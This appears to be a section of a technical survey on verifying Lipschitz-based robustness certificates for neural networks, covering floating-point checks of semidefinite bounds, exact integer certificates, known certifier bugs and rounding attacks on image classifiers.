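On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A second network of the same size, trained for radius 1, has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Certifying larger perturbations thus still lowers clean accuracy substantially. *LiST* attributes much of the difficulty to the rigid constraint, which often prevents a network from producing large margins.

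### A use in control

In control, a built-in Lipschitz bound can also speed up proofs of stability. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a controller network together with a network that acts as a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the system. If this number falls as the system moves, whatever the allowed disturbance, the system ends up near its target state and stays there.

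Training penalises violations only at sampled states, so it does not guarantee that the condition holds between them. A separate algorithm therefore divides the state space into small regions and checks the condition on each. The networks use spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers or sandwich layers, and their known Lipschitz bounds yield bounds on second and third derivatives. These derivative bounds let the algorithm check larger regions at once. Wei and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems, including a pendulum, a quadrotor and a robot arm.

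Networks that satisfy the conditions by construction are less expressive than unconstrained ones. This is acceptable for a Lyapunov function because multiplying it by a positive constant leaves it valid, so a network that can produce only |x|/2 is as useful as one that produces |x|. A controller can't be rescaled in this way, so it may need a larger Lipschitz bound.

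## Checking a computed certificate

The proofs so far assume exact real numbers, but a program computes the multipliers to about 16 significant digits and stops once its answer is close enough. The matrix inequality therefore may not hold, and anyone deciding whether to accept the reported bound L needs to check it. The check uses only the weights, the activation functions, the multipliers and L. It doesn't require trusting the program, because valid multipliers that pass every stage prove the bound however they were found.

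### What a solver means by "feasible"

A semidefinite solver reports success when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance. According to *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007), the matrix it returns is generally not semidefinite and has a cluster of slightly negative eigenvalues.

How much harm this does depends on scale. The network y = ReLU(1000x) has W_1 = 1000, W_2 = 1 and Lipschitz constant 1000. Suppose a solver reports λ = F = 2·10⁻⁶, which means L = 707. The joint matrix is

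```
[  1       -0.001 ]
[ -0.001    0     ]
```

The matrix's smallest eigenvalue is about −10⁻⁶, so a solver with that tolerance could accept a bound that is 29% too low. The tolerance is a problem here because λ and F are barely larger than it. Multiplying the second row and column by 1,000 doesn't change whether the matrix is semidefinite, but it makes the smallest eigenvalue −0.62, which is too negative for any solver to accept.

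*Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) presents what appears to be the first semidefinite solver with a computer-checked proof of correctness. The proof guarantees only that a returned solution approximately satisfies the constraints, and it treats floating-point operations as exact, so multipliers from this solver need the same check as any others.

### Why the best bounds are the most delicate

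*Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) notes that solvers usually return solutions close to the boundary, where the smallest eigenvalue is almost zero. In network A, the smallest eigenvalue gets close to zero as λ approaches 2.

| λ | Smallest eigenvalue of M_1 | Largest divided by smallest | Limit for L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.095 | 20 | 1.026 |
| 1.99 | 0.00995 | 200 | 1.0025 |
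| 2 − 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 2·10⁸ | 1 + 2.5·10⁻⁹ |

Near λ = 2, the smallest eigenvalue is about four times the amount by which L exceeds the true constant. The third column gives an upper bound on how much a relative error in M_1 can grow when we invert it for the next layer. In the last row, a solver's tolerance could be larger than the smallest eigenvalue.

Rounding can also make an indefinite matrix look positive definite. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and the matrix

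```
[ 9.91   9.95 ]
[ 9.95   9.97 ]
```

The exact Schur complement is 9.97 − 9.95²/9.91 = −0.02, so the matrix is not positive definite. But the computer rounds 9.95/9.91 to 1.00, multiplies it by 9.95 and subtracts the result from 9.97, which gives +0.02. Double precision, the standard 16-digit format, also introduces rounding errors, but in much later digits, and these errors add up in large matrices.

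### A checking procedure

1. Load the weights exactly as the deployed network stores them, and include any scaling of the inputs. If preprocessing divides pixel values by 0.25, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the original pixels is four times as large.
2. Confirm that each Λ_i is diagonal and has no negative entries. Multipliers that couple different neurons, as in LipSDP-Network, are invalid however accurately a solver computes them.
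3. Confirm the slope bounds of every activation function.
4. Rebuild the matrices from the weights and multipliers, and prove that they are positive definite with a method that accounts for rounding.
5. If the proof narrowly fails, raise L slightly or adjust the multipliers, and try again.
6. Compare L with the norm-product bound above and with sampled gradients below.
7. Allow for rounding in the deployed network before using L to certify an image.

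A quick test for step 3 uses the bounds α and β on the slopes. Their product can't exceed the square of their average, because the difference is (β − α)²/4. The constants that *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* misprints for leaky ReLU fail this test. With γ = 0.01, the printed product is 0.505 and the square of the printed average is 0.25. A program that used these constants would rely on an inequality that is false for every nonzero change, and could appear to prove an L arbitrarily close to zero by increasing the multiplier.

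### Proving that a matrix is positive definite

Cholesky factorisation eliminates one variable at a time and takes the square root of each pivot. In exact arithmetic, all the pivots are positive only if the matrix is positive definite. In floating-point arithmetic, the factorisation may succeed even when the matrix is not positive definite, as in the three-digit example.

Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, turns the ordinary factorisation into a proof. For a matrix with n rows, let c be about

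(n + 1) · 1.1·10⁻¹⁶ · (sum of the diagonal entries),

plus a tiny allowance for numbers too small to store accurately. Subtract c from every diagonal entry, rounding down, and factorise the result in double precision. If the factorisation finishes, the original matrix is positive definite. For a layer of 100 neurons with diagonal entries near 1, c is only about 10⁻¹². In Rump's tests on large sparse matrices, some with about 90,000 rows, the whole procedure took less than 1% longer than the factorisation alone.

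A similar test can prove that the multipliers fail. If the factorisation still fails after we add a suitable amount to the diagonal, the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Neither test gives an answer in a narrow band between the two. *Numerical methods for accurate computation of the eigenvalues of Hermitian matrices* (2020) warns that rounding a matrix for storage can make it indefinite even when theory guarantees that the intended matrix is positive definite. An ordinary factorisation that fails near zero therefore doesn't show that the multipliers are bad.

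Applying Rump's test to each stage matrix separately is not enough, because the computed M_2 depends on a rounded inverse of M_1 and could be positive definite even if the exact M_2 is not. One solution is to factorise the joint matrix instead. Its entries come directly from the weights and multipliers, so their rounding errors are easy to bound, and Rump's test can cover these errors with a larger shift. A sparse factorisation skips most of the zeros, much as the recursion does. For 100 inputs, 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons and diagonal entries near 1, the simple formula gives a shift of about 10⁻⁸. Rump's sharper formula, which uses the pattern of zeros, gives about 2·10⁻¹⁰.

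We can also check the layers separately using the matrices X_i from the formulation by Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer. We subtract a small multiple of I from each computed M_i and store the result as X_i. Then we apply Rump's test to each inequality between neighbouring layers and to the final one. Any X_i that satisfy these inequalities prove the bound, even if they came from rounded calculations, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

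Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) rechecks a solver's output with an interval version of the factorisation. This check can confirm only matrices that are positive definite by a sufficient margin, so the paper loosens its bounds by a factor slightly above 1.

### An exact certificate by hand

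Exact arithmetic makes error bounds unnecessary. *A computer-assisted proof of one-cell snaking and lattice trapping* (2026) uses it to check that a matrix Q is positive definite. The program uses a floating-point factorisation to choose a triangular integer matrix B with no zeros on its diagonal, then computes BQBᵀ in exact integers. If BQBᵀ meets the row condition from Gershgorin's theorem, Q is positive definite. A poor choice of B can make the check fail, but it cannot make the check pass when Q is not positive definite.

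For network A with λ = 1.9 and F = 0.9, multiplying the joint matrix by 20 gives integers:

```
Q = [  20  -19   19 ]      B = [   1    0    0 ]
    [ -19   20  -18 ]          [  19   20    0 ]
    [  19  -18   20 ]          [ -19    0   20 ]
```

The product is

```
BQBᵀ = [ 20    0    0 ]
       [  0  780   20 ]
       [  0   20  780 ]
```

Every diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which proves L = 1.0541 for network A without any rounding. Exact arithmetic can also confirm L = 1 at λ = 2, where the joint matrix is singular, because its quadratic form is a perfect square. Rump's test cannot confirm this case, because an arbitrarily small change to a singular matrix can make it indefinite.

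### Giving up a little of L

For network A with λ = 1.99, raising L by 0.1% above its limit gives the matrix in the final condition a smallest eigenvalue of 0.004. Rounding errors in a matrix of this size are around 10⁻¹⁶, so this small increase in L leaves a wide margin.

Raising L doesn't help if an earlier stage has failed. Suppose a solver returns λ = 2.001 and F = 1 for network A. M_1 then has an eigenvalue of −0.001 in a direction that doesn't affect the output, so no F > 0 works. Mixing in a small share of a safe solution fixes this. ECLipsE-Fast's formula gives λ = 1, which allows F = 0.45. Combining 99% of the solver's solution with 1% of the safe one gives λ = 1.991 and F = 0.9945, which pass the check and prove L = 1.003.

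Averaging the solver's solution with the safe one, as was done earlier to avoid singular stage matrices, works at any depth. If the joint matrix's smallest eigenvalue is at least −τ for the solver's solution and at least σ > 0 for the safe one, then giving the safe solution any share above τ/(σ + τ) makes the joint matrix for the average positive definite.

### Comparing L with other bounds

A bound above the norm-product bound may be valid, but it is useless because the norm-product bound is tighter, and it suggests poor multipliers or a solver that stopped early. A bound is false if it is smaller than the norm of the network's gradient at any point where no ReLU is switching. Finding no such point in a sample doesn't prove the bound.

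The norms also need care, because power iteration, a common way to find the largest singular value, approaches it from below. For the matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, whose largest singular value is 2, the first two estimates starting from (1, 1) are 1.58 and 1.96. Gram iteration approaches the value from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M by MᵀM, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further roots to undo the squaring. For the same matrix it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

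In the layer-by-layer method, an underestimated eigenvalue in the middle of the network affects only the choice of multiplier, and a rigorous check will reveal any failure. At the last step, the same error makes L too small. Xu and Sivaranjani compute 1/F directly from M_{l−1}⁻¹, because finding F first would require inverting W_lᵀW_l, which may be singular. The direct computation is more stable, but L should still be rounded up and checked against the final condition.

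### Errors in certification software

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a norm during power iteration. With very small weights, this made the Lipschitz constant far too small. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved one layer's weights and doubled the next layer's, which leaves the network essentially unchanged. At radius 1.58, the certifier then reported 98.42% of 10,000 test digits as correct and robust, but attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the digits it had certified.
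- The code certified any output with equal scores for all classes, at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary.
- For extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero.

Their replacement uses Gram iteration in exact fractions, and the program verifier Dafny checks a proof that the code is correct. The proof assumes a few standard facts about norms. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the certifier proved 95.74% of test images robust at radius 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified code. Computing the bounds in exact fractions is slow. It took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but certifying each image then took only about 8 milliseconds.

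This certifier uses products of norms rather than the joint condition. A verified checker for matrix inequalities would also need a verified test of positive definiteness. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Roux formally proved an error bound for floating-point Cholesky factorisation and used it in such a test. Hart describes a related checker by Martin-Dorel and Roux, verified in the proof assistant Rocq.

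### Attacks that exploit rounding

The last step of certification, computing the radius from the margin, can also go wrong. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples just inside radii that rounding had made too large. Their attack moves from the image straight towards the decision boundary and then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. It succeeded in over 50% of trials with random linear classifiers and in up to 15% with an MNIST network.

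These rates use a perturbation's computed length to decide whether it is inside the radius. With a guaranteed upper bound on the length instead, the rates were lower but still above zero. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius isn't a reliable defence, because the error depends on the data and the model. Some attacks succeeded even with a margin of 0.1. The paper recommends interval arithmetic.

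Even a perfectly computed certificate describes the network in real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every layer. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the Lipschitz condition itself can fail for the deployed network. Even when two inputs are almost identical, rounding may push their outputs apart by a step that doesn't shrink with the distance between them. Murray found counterexamples to certificates from the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues. For normally trained networks, these counterexamples occurred only at radii between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶, and a search at the standard radii found none.

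An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in floating point it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. On a similarly modified CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. The joint condition ignores biases too, so a matrix inequality would give the modified network the same L as the original.

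Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. In the notation used here, a margin m computed by the deployed network certifies radius r if

m > √2 · L · r + E_1 + E_2,

where E_1 bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the image itself and E_2 bounds it over the whole ball. A separate check rules out numbers too large to store. The method accepts any valid Lipschitz bound, including one from a matrix inequality. The table shows the percentage of test images certified.

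| Network | Real arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The last column shows results with tighter rounding terms, obtained by also running the network in double precision. The CIFAR-10 network loses the most because its inputs have large norms, about 207 times the certified radius, and the rounding terms grow with the input's norm. A network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on a handwriting task. Murray also ran Gram iteration in double precision while tracking errors, which cut the 19-hour calculation to about 20 seconds. Rocq checks the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

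The result can also depend on the order of operations. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that use such differences to detect where they are running and change their predictions. Their attacks misled every verifier they tested. Murray's error bound holds for any order of summation, but it doesn't cover hardware that departs from the standard rounding rules, or activations such as tanh that introduce their own rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no images.

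### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| L is below an observed gradient norm | Coupled multipliers, wrong slope bounds or omitted input scaling | Confirm the violation with two actual inputs, then reject L |
| L is above the norm-product bound | Poor multipliers, or a solver that stopped early | Use the norm-product bound, or run the solver longer |
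| L keeps falling towards zero as multipliers grow | Wrong slope constants, or a pseudo-inverse used without the range condition | Compare αβ with the squared average slope, and check the joint matrix |
| A stage matrix is nearly singular | Multipliers close to their limit | Mix in a small share of a safe solution |
| Factorisation succeeds, but fails after Rump's shift | Too little margin for rounding | Raise L slightly, or use higher precision or exact arithmetic |
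| The result changes with the solver | Different tolerances, poor scaling or tied multipliers | Rescale, check each set of multipliers and keep the smallest L that passes |
| The deployed network changes its prediction inside the certified radius | Rounding, large biases, or weights that differ from the certified ones | Certify the stored weights and add rounding terms to the required margin |
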